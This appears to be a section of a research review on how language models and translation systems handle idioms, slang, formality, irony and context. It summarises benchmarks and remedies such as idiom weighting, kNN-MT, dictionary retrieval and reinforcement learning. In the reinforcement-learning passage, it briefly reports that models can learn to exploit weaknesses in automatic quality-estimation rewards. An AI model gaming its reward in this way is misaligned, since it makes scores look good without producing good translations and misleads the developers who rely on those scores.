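The models in Ye and colleagues' test did worse when the target language was neither Chinese nor English, and they chose the literal translation more often. The gap was small for Gemini and large for Claude Haiku and Qwen. Ye and colleagues describe this as a problem of low-resource languages, meaning those with little text to train on. But the nine languages in the main test were Chinese, English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Polish, Finnish and Japanese, none of which is as short of text as many other languages are. They also collected idioms in Arabic, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese, but found too few matching pairs to include them.

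Moroccan Arabic, or Darija, is a better test of what happens when training text is scarce. It is mainly spoken and has no standard spelling. In Darija, someone "cut from a tree" has no family, and someone with "dough in his belly" is hiding something. For *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues compiled 1,801 sentences containing idioms, metaphors and proverbs, and tested how well 19 models translated them into English.

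For three of the models, they checked 100 translations each by hand. A translation could receive more than one label.

| Label | GPT-4.1 | Atlas-Chat 9B | Jais 590M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57 | 34 | 3 |
| Literal translation | 43 | 41 | 18 |
| Changed meaning | 7 | 27 | 18 |
| Invented content | 0 | 0 | 59 |

GPT-4.1's most common error was literal translation. It made this error about as often as Atlas-Chat, a much smaller model built for Darija, and did better mainly because it changed the meaning in other ways far less often. The smallest model made more basic errors, such as translating a saying about adding to an already heavy burden as "What have you done to them? They're dead!"

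Some of the 43 literal translations may still be understandable. GPT-4.1 translated the same saying as "He couldn't handle one elephant, and they gave him more elephants", and most readers would understand the point. But its version of "what goes around comes around" was "Life goes around", which loses the idea that people get what they deserve.

R'baiti and colleagues also had an LLM rate how well each translation preserved the meaning, from 1 to 5. When the expression appeared in a sentence, GPT-4.1 averaged 3.82 and Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, averaged 3.68. The best of Meta's NLLB models, which are NMT systems, averaged 1.62. Human raters, who saw 20 translations from each model, gave both LLMs about 3.5 and the same NLLB model 1.65. The gap between LLMs and NMT is large in Darija, but the hand count of errors did not include the Claude models. Gemini also wrote many of the sentences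 from the intended meaning, and native speakers then corrected them, so they may give clearer clues than real conversation does.

Results again differed between choosing a meaning and translating. When the models only had to choose between the intended and literal meanings, GPT-4.1 chose correctly for 62% of the sentences, where guessing would give 50%. After seeing six worked examples, it reached 98%. Because so few examples helped so much, the model probably had trouble with the task as well as the language, so the 62% is weak evidence of how well it understands Darija.

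Urdu is written in two scripts. Formal writing uses a form of the Arabic alphabet, while text messages and social media often use Latin letters with no fixed spelling. Khan and Akter (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms*, tested translation systems on the same 2,000 sentences in both scripts. They scored the English translations with XCOMET, an automatic system that rates quality from 0 to 1. In the formal script, Gemini 3 scored 0.77, Google Translate 0.64 and two NLLB models 0.61 and 0.62. In Latin letters, Gemini 3 scored 0.70, Google Translate 0.56 and the larger NLLB model 0.34.

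A score of 0.77 does not mean that 77% of the idioms were right. Marmonier and colleagues found that many automatic scoring systems favour literal translations, so their scores are also a doubtful guide here. The ranking is more useful than the scores, and it shows how much informal spelling can worsen a translation. Even the top model made mistakes that could cause confusion. One Urdu sentence meant that a woman panicked when she heard sudden news. Asked simply to translate it, Gemini 3 wrote "Her hands and feet swelled up", which an English reader would take for a medical symptom.

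### The models of 2026

The closest measurement for more recent models concerns slang. *CULTURE-CMT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested translation into English on 572 Chinese social media comments whose meaning depended on slang, the surrounding discussion or both. With the original post supplied and reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each failed to convey the meaning of 22.9% of the comments, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max failed on 20.3%.

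The two tests measured different things, so setting this result beside GPT-4's 28% doesn't show that little has changed since 2023. Wu and colleagues started with 40,000 comments and kept the difficult ones, identified partly by checking where different translations disagreed. Slang also changes quickly, while most idioms are old and appear in dictionaries, so idioms may well be easier for a model to translate. An automatic judge marked the translations. On a separate set of 432 translations, it agreed with people about whether the meaning had come across only 77% of the time, which leaves considerable doubt about a failure rate of about 20%.

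For *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) gathered 3,456 inputs in 109 languages. Contributors chose these inputs because leading models translated them badly. The collection shows that strong models still fail, but the researchers warn that it does not estimate the quality a typical user would see.

They argue that ordinary tests have become too easy, and illustrate this with a sentence from the 2026 round of WMT, the yearly conference on machine translation. The sentence describes what is evidently a racehorse as "travelling beautifully". In Czech, Google Translate used a verb for going on a journey, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote that the horse ran. One sentence cannot establish a trend, but Raunak and colleagues noticed the same difference in 2023.

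Nobody appears to have published, at WMT or elsewhere, how often the leading models of late 2026 mistranslate ordinary idioms, even for English and Chinese.

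## Training and prompting models to translate the figurative meaning

Developers can reduce literal renderings of idioms by changing the training so that the model learns more idioms, or by supplying an idiom's meaning at the time of translation. Liu and colleagues tested a version of each approach in 2023. Their model, an encoder–decoder with 360 million parameters, was tiny by today's standards, but they checked whether translations of literal uses got worse, which later studies often don't do.

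### Weighting idioms and reusing past translations

Ordinary training counts every sentence equally. Liu and colleagues listed idioms in French, Finnish and Japanese, found the training sentences that contained them, and made those sentences count for more. If $A$ is the set of sentences containing a listed phrase and $\ell$ is the loss on one sentence pair, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha^{\mathbb{1}(x^{(i)} \in A)}\, \ell\left(y^{(i)}, p_\theta(x^{(i)})\right)$$

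The exponent is 1 for a sentence in $A$ and 0 for any other, so each sentence in $A$ counts $\alpha$ times. The chosen weight was 10 for French and 3 for the other two languages.

In the invented "bucket" example, 100 of the 10,000 occurrences were idiomatic, and ignoring the idiom added 560 to the total loss. With a weight of 10, those 100 sentences count as 1,000, and ignoring the idiom adds about 3,340. Training then pushes the model about six times as hard to learn the idiom.

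The second method, kNN-MT (nearest-neighbour machine translation), adds a searchable memory of past translations. For every word in the training translations, the system stores the model's hidden state just before that word, together with the word itself. When it translates a new sentence, it finds the 20 stored states most like the current one, turns the words that followed them into a probability distribution, and mixes this with the model's own prediction:

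$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + (1-\lambda)\, p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the model is translating the sentence about the French driver who did a "queue de poisson". In this invented example, the model gives "made" a probability of 0.6 and "cut" 0.1 after "He", while the stored examples give "made" 0.1 and "cut" 0.9. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, the combined probability is 0.42 for "cut" and 0.40 for "made", so "cut" is chosen. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, "made" is chosen, with 0.50 against 0.26. Liu and colleagues used 0.4 for Finnish and Japanese but 0.2 for French, so in French the stored examples could change a word only when the model's own choice was fairly close.

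They graded the translations themselves, giving 0 for a severe error in meaning, 0.5 for a major one and 1 otherwise. The table shows the results as percentages.

| | French | Finnish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on idioms, original model | 61.8 | 48.0 | 41.5 |
| With kNN-MT | 66.6 | 55.6 | 42.9 |
| With extra weight | 70.1 | 56.0 | 46.4 |
| With both | 74.6 | 61.9 | 46.0 |
| Accuracy on literal uses, original model | 70.4 | 76.9 | 64.8 |
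| With both | 74.3 | 81.4 | 64.3 |
| Severe errors on idioms, original model | 30.4 | 42.6 | 46.4 |
| With both | 19.8 | 32.4 | 44.6 |

Together the two methods raised accuracy on idioms by about 13 points in French and 14 in Finnish, and by 10.4 on average across the three languages. Severe errors fell by an average of 7.52 points. Translations of literal uses did not get noticeably worse, although the French and Finnish test sets each contained only about 80 of them.

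Japanese gained much less, probably because its model had 1.6 million training sentences, compared with 33.8 million for French. On unrelated sentences from TED talks, the combined method made the Japanese model slightly worse, while the other two models improved. Common idioms also remained easier to translate than rare ones. Neither extra weight in training nor a memory of past translations helps with an idiom that never occurs in the training data.

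### Putting the meaning in the prompt

A developer using an LLM can put the idiom's meaning in the prompt instead of retraining the model. *Translate Meanings, Not Just Words* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces IdiomKB, a dictionary built for this purpose. It explains each of its 3,990 English, 8,643 Chinese and 270 Japanese idioms in all three languages.

One of the study's test sentences, from a Chinese report, used an idiom to say that it would answer certain concerns together so that the discussion would run without a break. A model with 6.7 billion parameters left the idiom out. When a definition came before the sentence, explaining that the idiom means finishing a job in one go without a pause, the model wrote "To make the discussion flow smoothly".

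GPT-4 graded the Chinese–English translations from 1 to 3. The dictionary definitions raised the small model's average from 1.66 to 2.08. When the small model wrote its own definitions, its average was only 1.69, so it lacked knowledge of the idioms. GPT-4's average rose less with the dictionary, from 2.73 to 2.86, and it was grading its own translations.

LLMs also wrote the IdiomKB dictionary. People who checked 100 of its Chinese definitions gave them an average of 2.92 out of 3, but Kim and colleagues object that nobody verified the collection as a whole. IdiomKB also has only 270 Japanese idioms, while Liu and colleagues collected 1,336 from a handful of websites. A newer resource, *IdiomX: A Multilingual Benchmark for Idiom Understanding, Retrieval, and Interpretation*, covers only English, Arabic and French, and an LLM wrote part of it too.

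Instructions in the prompt can help even without a dictionary. Khan and Akter compared a plain request to translate Urdu with one that asked for "natural expressions" and the cultural meaning. In the formal script, the average automatic score rose from 0.66 to 0.72 with the second prompt. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models had to define queer slang rather than translate it. All the models did worst when they saw only the term. When told that the term was slang and given an example sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every definition in a hand-checked sample right.

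### One idiom from detection to translation

A complete dictionary system has four steps, and an error at any of them can spoil the result. *SlangDIT* (Liang, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a collection of English film dialogue with Chinese translations, includes the example "As I recall, you've always carried a torch for Oldsmobiles". The speaker means that the other person has always loved these cars.

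The system first has to detect the idiom. The dictionary lists "carry a torch", so a search for those exact words misses "carried a torch". Reducing each word to its base form solves that, but the search may still miss "carried a secret torch". The IdiomKB experiments skipped detection by telling the system which idiom to look up. Liang and colleagues tested detection with Qwen2.5, an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 70 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed terms and false alarms. It scored 51 on terms with more than one meaning.

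The next step, the lookup, can find nothing or the wrong entry. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the Chinese term for adsorbed water (water that clings to a surface). The search returned an idiom that shares one character with the term and means to seek favour by attaching oneself to the powerful. The finished translation described water as "attaching itself to the biological materials".

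The third step is disambiguation. "Carried a torch" is literal in "The athlete proudly carried a torch during the opening ceremony of the Olympics", but it means devotion to a cause in "She carried a torch for environmental conservation". A system that inserts the first definition it finds will mistranslate the sentence about the athlete as one about admiration.

Finally, the model has to fit the meaning into the sentence. The Chinese version of the Oldsmobile line simply says that the person has always been especially fond of them. But a correct definition can make a good translation worse. Li, Liu and colleagues give the example of a Chinese idiom about a dog biting Lü Dongbin, a kindly immortal, which people say to someone who mistakes help for harm. Without the dictionary, their model wrote "Don't bite the hand that helps you". With a dictionary entry that explained both the image and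 its meaning, it wrote "You're just like the dog that bit Lü Dongbin", which would confuse most English readers.

In *Exposing the Cracks*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) studied failed lookups by deliberately giving models wrong definitions. For a Finnish idiom meaning "down the drain", the false entries included the literal "to Kankkula's well" and the opposite, "to good use". Models tended to adopt whatever definition they received, especially in languages with less training data, and grew more confident as their accuracy fell. A model that reasoned before answering was no better at catching the errors and often justified them. Training and prompting could make models more sceptical, but the models then made less use of correct definitions. The researchers had another LLM invent the errors, so the experiment does not show how often a real dictionary misleads a model.

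### Learning when to look something up

A system could avoid some of this damage by consulting the dictionary only when it needs to. Li, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to make that choice through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. For each sentence, the model made eight attempts and could translate at once or search IdiomKB first. Each attempt $i$ received a reward $R_i$, based half on an automatic quality score and half on an LLM's grade, with deductions for garbled or overlong output. Training then used the attempt's advantage over the group:

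$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_8)}$$

If the attempts that used the dictionary scored above the average $\bar{R}$, searching became more likely for sentences of that kind, so nobody had to label which sentences needed a search. The model needed to practice searching beforehand, because its first queries were so poor that it would otherwise have learned never to search.

The researchers compared the selective model, which chose when to search, with two similarly trained models, one that never searched and one that always did. An LLM deducted points for translation errors, from 1 for a minor error to 25 for a critical one. From English into Chinese, the average deduction was 2.25 for the model that never searched, 2.24 for the one that always searched and 1.85 for the selective model. The selective model searched when translating 77% of the English sentences but 31% of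 the Chinese ones. Twenty Chinese-speaking students also preferred its translations to those of the model that always searched, though they saw only 32 sentences, and half of those tested factual knowledge instead of idioms.

The gain almost disappeared with a stronger translator. When the small model ran the searches for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude's average deduction went from 0.99 to 0.97 into Chinese and from 0.92 to 0.94 into English. Claude also judged the translations, which weakens the comparison, but the result makes sense if a large model has already learned most idioms in a standard dictionary. A dictionary should help more with small models, such as those that run on a phone, and with languages in which large models have learned fewer idioms. Results for English and Chinese cannot show whether the second prediction is right.

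Reinforcement learning also depends on a reward that accurately measures translation quality. *Mending the Holes* (2026) addresses models that learn to exploit weaknesses in quality estimation (QE), the automatic scoring of a translation against the source text alone. It adds two checks to the reward, one on the output language and one on how well the words of the two sentences match. The word-matching check could be a problem for idioms, because a good paraphrase such as "de justesse" for "by the skin of his teeth" leaves words unmatched and so might score lower than a literal translation.

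### Reasoning before translating

Liang and colleagues trained a model called SlangOWL to translate in written steps. It looks for slang, checks whether the term has several meanings, explains the one that fits, and then translates. They used another LLM to write the reasoning for the training examples.

SlangOWL scored 90 for detection on film lines containing ambiguous slang, compared with 51 for the untrained model of the same size. The effect on translation is less clear. GPT-4o graded the translations out of 100, once with only the source and once with a reference translation for comparison.

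| 14-billion-parameter model | Graded from the source | Graded against a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, translation only | 79.7 | 71.1 |
| Untrained, asked to detect and explain slang first | 75.7 | 67.2 |
| Trained on translations only | 76.7 | 71.4 |
| SlangOWL, trained on all the steps | 82.4 | 70.0 |

Asking an untrained model to go through the steps made its translations worse. Training a model on the steps produced the best score on one measure but a slightly lower score than plain translation on the other. Liang and colleagues also found that 88% of SlangOWL's translations were good when it identified and explained the slang correctly, compared with 19% when it did not. Understanding the slang may help, but some sentences may also just be easier both to explain and to translate.

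The model in Li, Liu and colleagues' study could choose whether to write out its reasoning. It did so about 90% of the time for texts that required factual knowledge, but hardly ever for idioms. A quick lookup may be enough to translate a familiar idiom.

### What the remedies cost

A definition can push a model towards plain language. Li, Liu and colleagues' model translated a Chinese warning as "Don't add fuel to the fire", which matches the original image exactly. When forced to use the dictionary, it wrote "Don't make it worse". The meaning survives in a business email, but a novelist might miss the fire. (The dataset's official answer, "Don't fight fire with fire", is itself wrong.)

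Proverbs make the choice harder because much of their effect comes from their wording. A model trained with reinforcement learning in *GRRM* (2026) translated "The grass is always greener on the other side" with a Chinese proverb about one mountain looking higher than another. A model in *WISDOM* (2026) translated a proverb word for word into French that no French speaker would recognise as a proverb. These are single examples. *Proverbs Run in Pairs* (2025) found that LLMs generally translated proverbs in conversation better than NMT models did, particularly between languages with plenty of training text or from similar cultures.

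All of these methods could also encourage models to read phrases figuratively when the speaker meant them literally. Liu and colleagues gave extra weight to any sentence containing a listed phrase, even when the phrase was meant literally. Their check on literal uses was reassuring, but their model started with a strong tendency to translate literally. Recent LLMs often favor figurative readings in comprehension tests, and a dictionary that offers only the figurative meaning could strengthen that bias.

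These methods also require more computation. The French memory for kNN-MT held 348 million entries, and the system searched it for every word it generated. In Liang and colleagues' data, the explanation of a slang term averaged about 75 Chinese characters and the translation about 13, so a model that explains first writes several times as much text, not counting its reasoning. Using a search engine adds a privacy risk because the query may reveal part of a confidential message.

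Companies that sell translation have to weigh these drawbacks against the benefit, and their public claims are hard to compare with the research. Google's launch example for Gemini in Google Translate, "stole my thunder", shows that the system can translate one idiom. A customer would need an error rate for a named language and model, measured on a set of sentences that includes literal uses of idioms.

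## Meaning that depends on the speaker, the situation or earlier sentences

Errors with context-dependent meaning have three causes, and each needs a different remedy.

Sometimes the input lacks information the system needs. The Japanese "tabemashita" ("ate"), on its own, doesn't specify who ate, so the system needs more context. In other cases the input contains the information but the model doesn't use it, and the model has to improve. The target language may also force a choice that the source leaves open. The Spanish "te voy a buscar", for instance, can mean "I'll pick you up" or "I'm going to come looking for you", and an English translation can convey only one. *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation* (2018) points out that when the target language requires a detail the source doesn't mark, the system has to infer it from context. If the context doesn't help, the software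 can still show both versions or look for a wording that avoids the choice.

These causes often occur together. A forced choice does no harm when the input contains the information needed and the model uses it. Researchers can tell the causes apart by translating a sentence alone and then with its context. An error that disappears when the context is added was caused by missing information, while one that remains shows that the model either ignored the context or misinterpreted it.

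### "You must be tired" in French

The English sentence "You must be tired" doesn't show how well the two people know each other or whether the tired person is a man or a woman, but a French translation normally has to show both.

| | To a man | To a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Tu dois être fatigué | Tu dois être fatiguée |
| Formal | Vous devez être fatigué | Vous devez être fatiguée |

(A speaker addressing several people has two more options, "fatigués" and "fatiguées".)

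One earlier sentence can determine how "You must be tired" should be translated into French. After "Mum, you've been on your feet since six", it should be "Tu dois être fatiguée". After "Welcome to the hotel, Madam", it should be "Vous devez être fatiguée". But "The flight was six hours late" only explains why the person is tired, so the translation could still use "tu" or "vous", and "fatigué" or "fatiguée".

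A wrong choice can sound rude even though every word is correct French. A hotel guest who hears "tu" from the receptionist may feel talked down to. "Vous" between old friends can sound cold or offended. The receptionist meant to be kind but cannot notice the problem, because English has only one "you". A human translator might avoid both choices with "La journée a dû être longue" ("It must have been a long day"), which suits any listener.

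### Measuring the effect of context

Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Translation Require Context?*, measured how much a translation depends on earlier sentences. They compared the probability that a model gives a translation $y$ of a source sentence $x$ with and without the context $C$:

$$\text{P-CXMI}(y, x, C) = \log \frac{q(y \mid x, C)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The name is short for pointwise cross-mutual information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Tu dois être fatiguée" a probability of 0.2 from the English sentence alone, and 0.8 when the sentence about Mum is included. The ratio is 4, so the value is its base-2 logarithm, 2 bits. The value is zero if the context makes no difference, as with the late flight, and negative if the context makes the translation less likely.

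The same formula works for single words. Suppose the 0.2 came from probabilities of 0.5 for "tu" and 0.4 for "fatiguée", and the context raises these to 0.9 and 0.89. "Tu" then scores 0.85 bits and "fatiguée" 1.15, which add up to the sentence's 2 bits. The other two words score zero, so the measure shows where in the sentence the context matters.

The measure does not show whether the model translates the sentence correctly. A rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.04 also scores 2 bits, but the model would still choose another translation. A model that ignores the context scores zero, even on a sentence for which any human would need it. The measure therefore finds cases in which context helped a particular model, but it can miss cases in which the model should have used the context.

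Fernandes and colleagues applied it to TED talks translated from English into 14 languages, then read the words with the highest scores. These fell into five groups: formality, pronouns, verb forms, words that should be translated the same way throughout, and words that the English leaves out. The researchers then wrote software to find such words in any translated text. Native speakers confirmed at least 88% of its labels in the first four groups. For omitted words they confirmed between 26% (Korean) and 78% (Chinese), so automatic results on omissions should be read with more caution.

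### Omitted subjects and pronouns

"Mada haratte imasen" is a complete Japanese sentence meaning that somebody has not paid yet. If the writer says in the previous sentence that they rang Ms Yamada about the rent, she owes the money. A system that translates "Mada haratte imasen" alone could easily write "I haven't paid yet" and make the writer the debtor. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of Japanese–English translation, lists swapped roles like this and pronouns of the wrong gender as frequent errors.

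Recent measurements mostly concern pronouns translated out of English, a related but distinct problem. In an example from *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023), two people are discussing a song and one asks "How does it haunt you?" The French translation of "it" has to be "elle" because the translator used "chanson" for "song", and "chanson" is feminine. If the translator had used "morceau", which is masculine, "il" would be correct. The system therefore needs access to its own translation of the earlier sentence as well as the original.

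Mohammed, Niculae and Zerva (2025), in *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding*, gave small open LLMs an English sentence, either alone or with up to five earlier sentences and their translations. Each model produced 50 translations of the sentence, and the researchers kept the one most similar to the rest. The scores below, for Brazilian Portuguese, measure out of 100 how well the output matched a human translation on the words that the software of Fernandes and colleagues had picked out.

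| Model | Pronouns, sentence alone | Pronouns, with context | Formality, sentence alone | Formality, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct 13B | 39 | 60 | 68 | 76 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 45 | 48 | 75 | 75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41 | 52 | 72 | 51 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 52 | 74 | 76 |

Context improved pronoun translation in every model, but the best score was only 60. Part of the shortfall comes from translations that rephrase the sentence to avoid the pronoun, which count as mismatches even though they are not errors. With context, formality improved clearly only in TowerInstruct and got much worse in Gemma.

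The older NLLB system, which saw one sentence at a time, scored 47 for pronouns and 76 for formality. Its formality score matched the best LLM's, even though it had no information about who was speaking. Mohammed and colleagues note that such a system is guessing, and that the most common form is often right. A formality score in the seventies is therefore no evidence that a model has identified the relationship between two people.

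### Formality and honorifics

Japanese and Korean speakers express respect and distance through verb endings and special vocabulary, so nearly every sentence involves a choice that English does not require. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) gives an example in which a speaker comforts a friend in Indonesian by saying "Zhiya, hal-hal di masa lalu yang telah terjadi, kita tidak bisa mengubahnya" (we can't change what happened in the past). Google Translate's Korean version has the same content, but it ends in "-seumnida", the formal style of news bulletins and announcements, so the consolation comes across as a statement of fact. The translation met only 2 of the 23 criteria for that line.

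The researchers had ten systems translate 5,624 such lines from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. For each line, the LLM Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote yes-or-no criteria about content, about intent and tone, and about social fit, which includes politeness and respect. A separate run of the same LLM judged the translations. The table shows the average percentage of criteria met across the ten systems.

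| Target language | Content | Intent and tone | Social fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 83 | 67 | 56 |
| Indonesian | 84 | 75 | 66 |
| Bengali | 85 | 72 | 68 |
| Arabic | 70 | 57 | 51 |

The averages include some weak systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten, met 90% of all criteria when it had a description of the situation and notes on the two cultures. Google Translate and the two other dedicated systems received only the sentence, so comparing them with the LLMs would partly measure the effect of the extra information.

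The drop from content to social fit is probably real, since every system showed it, but it may be smaller than the table shows. Native speakers who checked a sample were more lenient than the judge. Applying their judgments to the whole set raised the overall Korean figure from 61% to 80%, and the corrections were larger for tone and social fit than for content.

LLMs are also unreliable judges of Korean politeness. *LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants in cars, found that LLMs confused two neighbouring polite styles and that their agreement with people was only 0.69. Adding a simple program that checked the verb endings raised agreement to 0.94. Developers could run the same kind of check on a translation before showing it to anyone, if they know which style the situation calls for.

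### Irony

In one Punjabi example, an aunt scolds a relative for arriving late by announcing that the VIP is here and the programme can begin. All five LLMs tested in *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) took this for a warm welcome. A translation based on that reading, such as "Our special guest is here, so let's begin", would turn her reproach into a compliment.

But a model can miss the irony and still translate the sentence well. The literal English version is just as sarcastic as the Punjabi, as long as the reader knows that the relative is late. Word-for-word translation ruins most idioms, but it often preserves irony because the reader can still notice the mismatch between the words and the situation. Irony is more likely to be lost when a system rewrites freely to sound natural. LLMs do this more than NMT systems, which helps them with idioms but could make them worse at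 translating irony, though none of the tests described here measured that.

Singh and colleagues mostly measured comprehension. Four native speakers wrote 578 test items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, many of them questions about what a speaker meant. When one of the wrong answers was a literal reading, it accounted for 59% of the models' mistakes, compared with 33% expected by chance. Other items asked whether a statement followed from what someone had said. When the statement contradicted the speaker's real meaning, the models identified the contradiction only 23% of the time and answered that the statement followed 54% of the time. The models tested were open models with 8 billion to 111 billion parameters, and stronger commercial models may do better.

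### Indirect requests and refusals

A Hindi speaker who answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("Let's see, I'll try") is politely declining. The models in the same study interpreted the reply to mean that she intended to come. A literal English translation could also lead the host to expect her.

The correct translation is hard to determine. "I'm afraid I can't come" gives the host the right information, but it states outright what the speaker took care not to say. An interpreter could keep her words and add an explanation. Haznitrama and Oh allowed this in one of their prompts, which told the model to put any clarification in brackets. In a live conversation, though, an explanation could embarrass the speaker more than the misunderstanding would.

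Some indirect phrases are so fixed that they count as idioms. A Tamil mother who tells departing guests to "wet your hands and go" is inviting them to stay and eat, but a literal translation turns the invitation into a dismissal. Three of the five models interpreted the phrase as sending the guests home to eat, and two interpreted it as telling them to wash their hands.

Other phrases have an ordinary meaning but a different social effect. When a Punjabi aunt says "You look quite thin", she is expressing concern, while an English reader may hear criticism. Asked whether the aunt was mocking her relative, one model said yes and the other four said the sentence didn't settle it. (The authors write that all five saw mockery, but their own table of answers contradicts this.)

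Results varied greatly by language. On multiple-choice questions about requests, offers, refusals and warnings, four of the five models answered every Hindi question correctly and the fifth scored 90%. In Tamil, Gemma 4 scored 89% and the others scored between 33% and 44%. Each score seems to be based on only nine or ten questions, so small differences aren't meaningful, but the gap between the two languages is large. Since the models handled indirect speech well in Hindi, the lower Tamil scores may simply be because they were trained on less Tamil.

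### Slang and friendly insults

Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o check about 25,000 slang terms from film dialogue, and it classed nearly a third as having more than one meaning. The surrounding sentence may be enough to show which meaning is intended, but online comments often depend on a discussion that they do not mention.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a Chinese comment meaning "I can watch everyone except Ziwei. Ziwei has no fighting spirit." Ziwei is a character in a well-known television drama, and a reader of the translation would assume the comment was about her. But the comment appeared under a post about a tennis tournament in Rome, and tennis fans use the name for the player Alexander Zverev. A model that is given the post along with the comment can identify who is meant.

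The failure rates given earlier for such comments came from tests that included the discussion. The table compares them with the rates from tests without it and adds a fourth model, GLM-5.2, also with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Comment alone | With the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 24.0% | 20.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.1% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.8% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.7% | 22.9% |

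The discussion prevented some errors, but most remained. The comparison is slightly uneven because the automatic judge saw the discussion only when the model did. With reasoning on, the benefit still varied by model. The discussion reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's failures by 8.7 percentage points but did not reduce Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In a trial with 15 comments, context occasionally led a model to the wrong interpretation.

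Comments were hardest to translate when they used slang and also depended on the discussion. The best model was a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen that the researchers had trained on 1.2 million social media examples. With reasoning, it failed on 16% of comments that were difficult only because of slang, 12% that were difficult only because of context, and 27% that were difficult because of both. Even with the whole discussion as input, a model can fail because it lacks the meaning of a nickname or because it doesn't recognize that the nickname applies.

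Some words are friendly in one group and insulting in another, so translating them correctly requires knowledge of the speaker and the situation. Between close friends in Mexico, "¿Qué pasa, cabrón?" is an affectionate greeting, roughly "What's up, mate?" Translating it as "What's up, bastard?" makes the greeting sound hostile. The opposite mistake, translating a real insult as a friendly greeting, could hide a threat.

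There is little data on how often this happens, partly because researchers remove such words from their tests. Wu and colleagues screened out sensitive and inappropriate comments. Liang and colleagues discarded offensive lines before looking for slang. Haznitrama and Oh filtered out ordinary profanity, insults and slurs. Each had good reasons, but as a result we can learn little from the published error rates about the words most likely to cause offence.

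### Translating whole documents

*Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey of context-aware translation with LLMs, traces many errors with pronouns and omitted words to sentence-by-sentence translation. Giving LLMs more of the text has not solved the problem, as the pronoun scores and the social media results show.

Showing a model the earlier turns of a conversation improved its translations only slightly. Haznitrama and Oh had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite translate six-turn dialogues with and without the previous turns. Its score rose for all six language pairs when it had them, but by at most 2.4 percentage points, and three of the increases could have been due to chance. The test left little room for improvement, because the model already met about 93% of the criteria without the earlier turns, it had a description of the situation either way, and the criteria for dialogues were easier than those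 for single lines.

Letting a model adapt its translation to the context seems to matter as much as giving it the context. On a set of difficult lines, seven LLMs met 36.4% of the criteria when asked for a direct, literal translation and 40.3% when they also had a description of the situation. This small gain is misleading because both prompts told the models not to adapt the tone. The models met 49.0% when asked to consider purpose, audience and style, and 51.3% with notes on the two cultures. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 40.3% with the most basic prompt to 75.2% with the most detailed one. A user who types only "translate this" may therefore get a much worse translation than a strong model can produce.

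Progress on whole documents is also hard to verify. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, asked ten professional translators to score English texts translated into Korean. Some translations came from a single system. Others were patchworks of passages from different systems, so names and levels of politeness could change between paragraphs. The translators gave the single-system translations an average of 86.1 out of 100 and the patchworks 86.9. Fourteen automatic scoring methods did not penalise the patchworks either.

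Raters could detect the inconsistency. In a separate test with matched passages, three raters had to say which one read like the work of a single translator, and they picked the coherent one 87% of the time. On the standard scoring form, however, raters mark each passage separately and have no place to record that two passages do not fit together. A system could therefore improve in either consistency or score without improving in the other.

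Kim and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which Wafaa Mohammed and Vlad Niculae gave models corrupted context and found that gains in overall document quality did not carry over to pronouns. This seems to conflict with the pronoun gains in the Portuguese test, which Mohammed and Niculae also worked on. The two results are compatible if context can improve pronouns in some set-ups but the overall score is a poor guide to whether it has. Pronoun translation therefore has to be tested directly.

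### What the text does not contain

Even a complete transcript leaves out the speaker's tone of voice, which is often the only sign of whether "nice work" is praise or contempt. Haznitrama and Oh's test used only text, so it did not cover intonation. A speech translation system could in principle use the sound, but one that first turns speech into plain text loses the tone before it starts translating.

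The relationship between two people may not appear in the text either. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) compares ways of asking GPT-4.5 to translate a work email into Japanese. The simplest prompt contains only the request and the email. A fuller one includes the fact that an employee in the United States is writing to a Japanese supervisor, and another adds that Japanese business writing requires honorifics. The employee knows these details, but the email may not mention them.

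Professional translators ask for such facts. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) describes the translation brief, in which a client explains what the text is for, where it will appear and who will read it. Most people who use translation software have never heard of a brief. Someone translating "You must be tired" could add "to my boss, a woman" and reduce the four French versions to one, but a person who knows no French has no reason to think of doing so.

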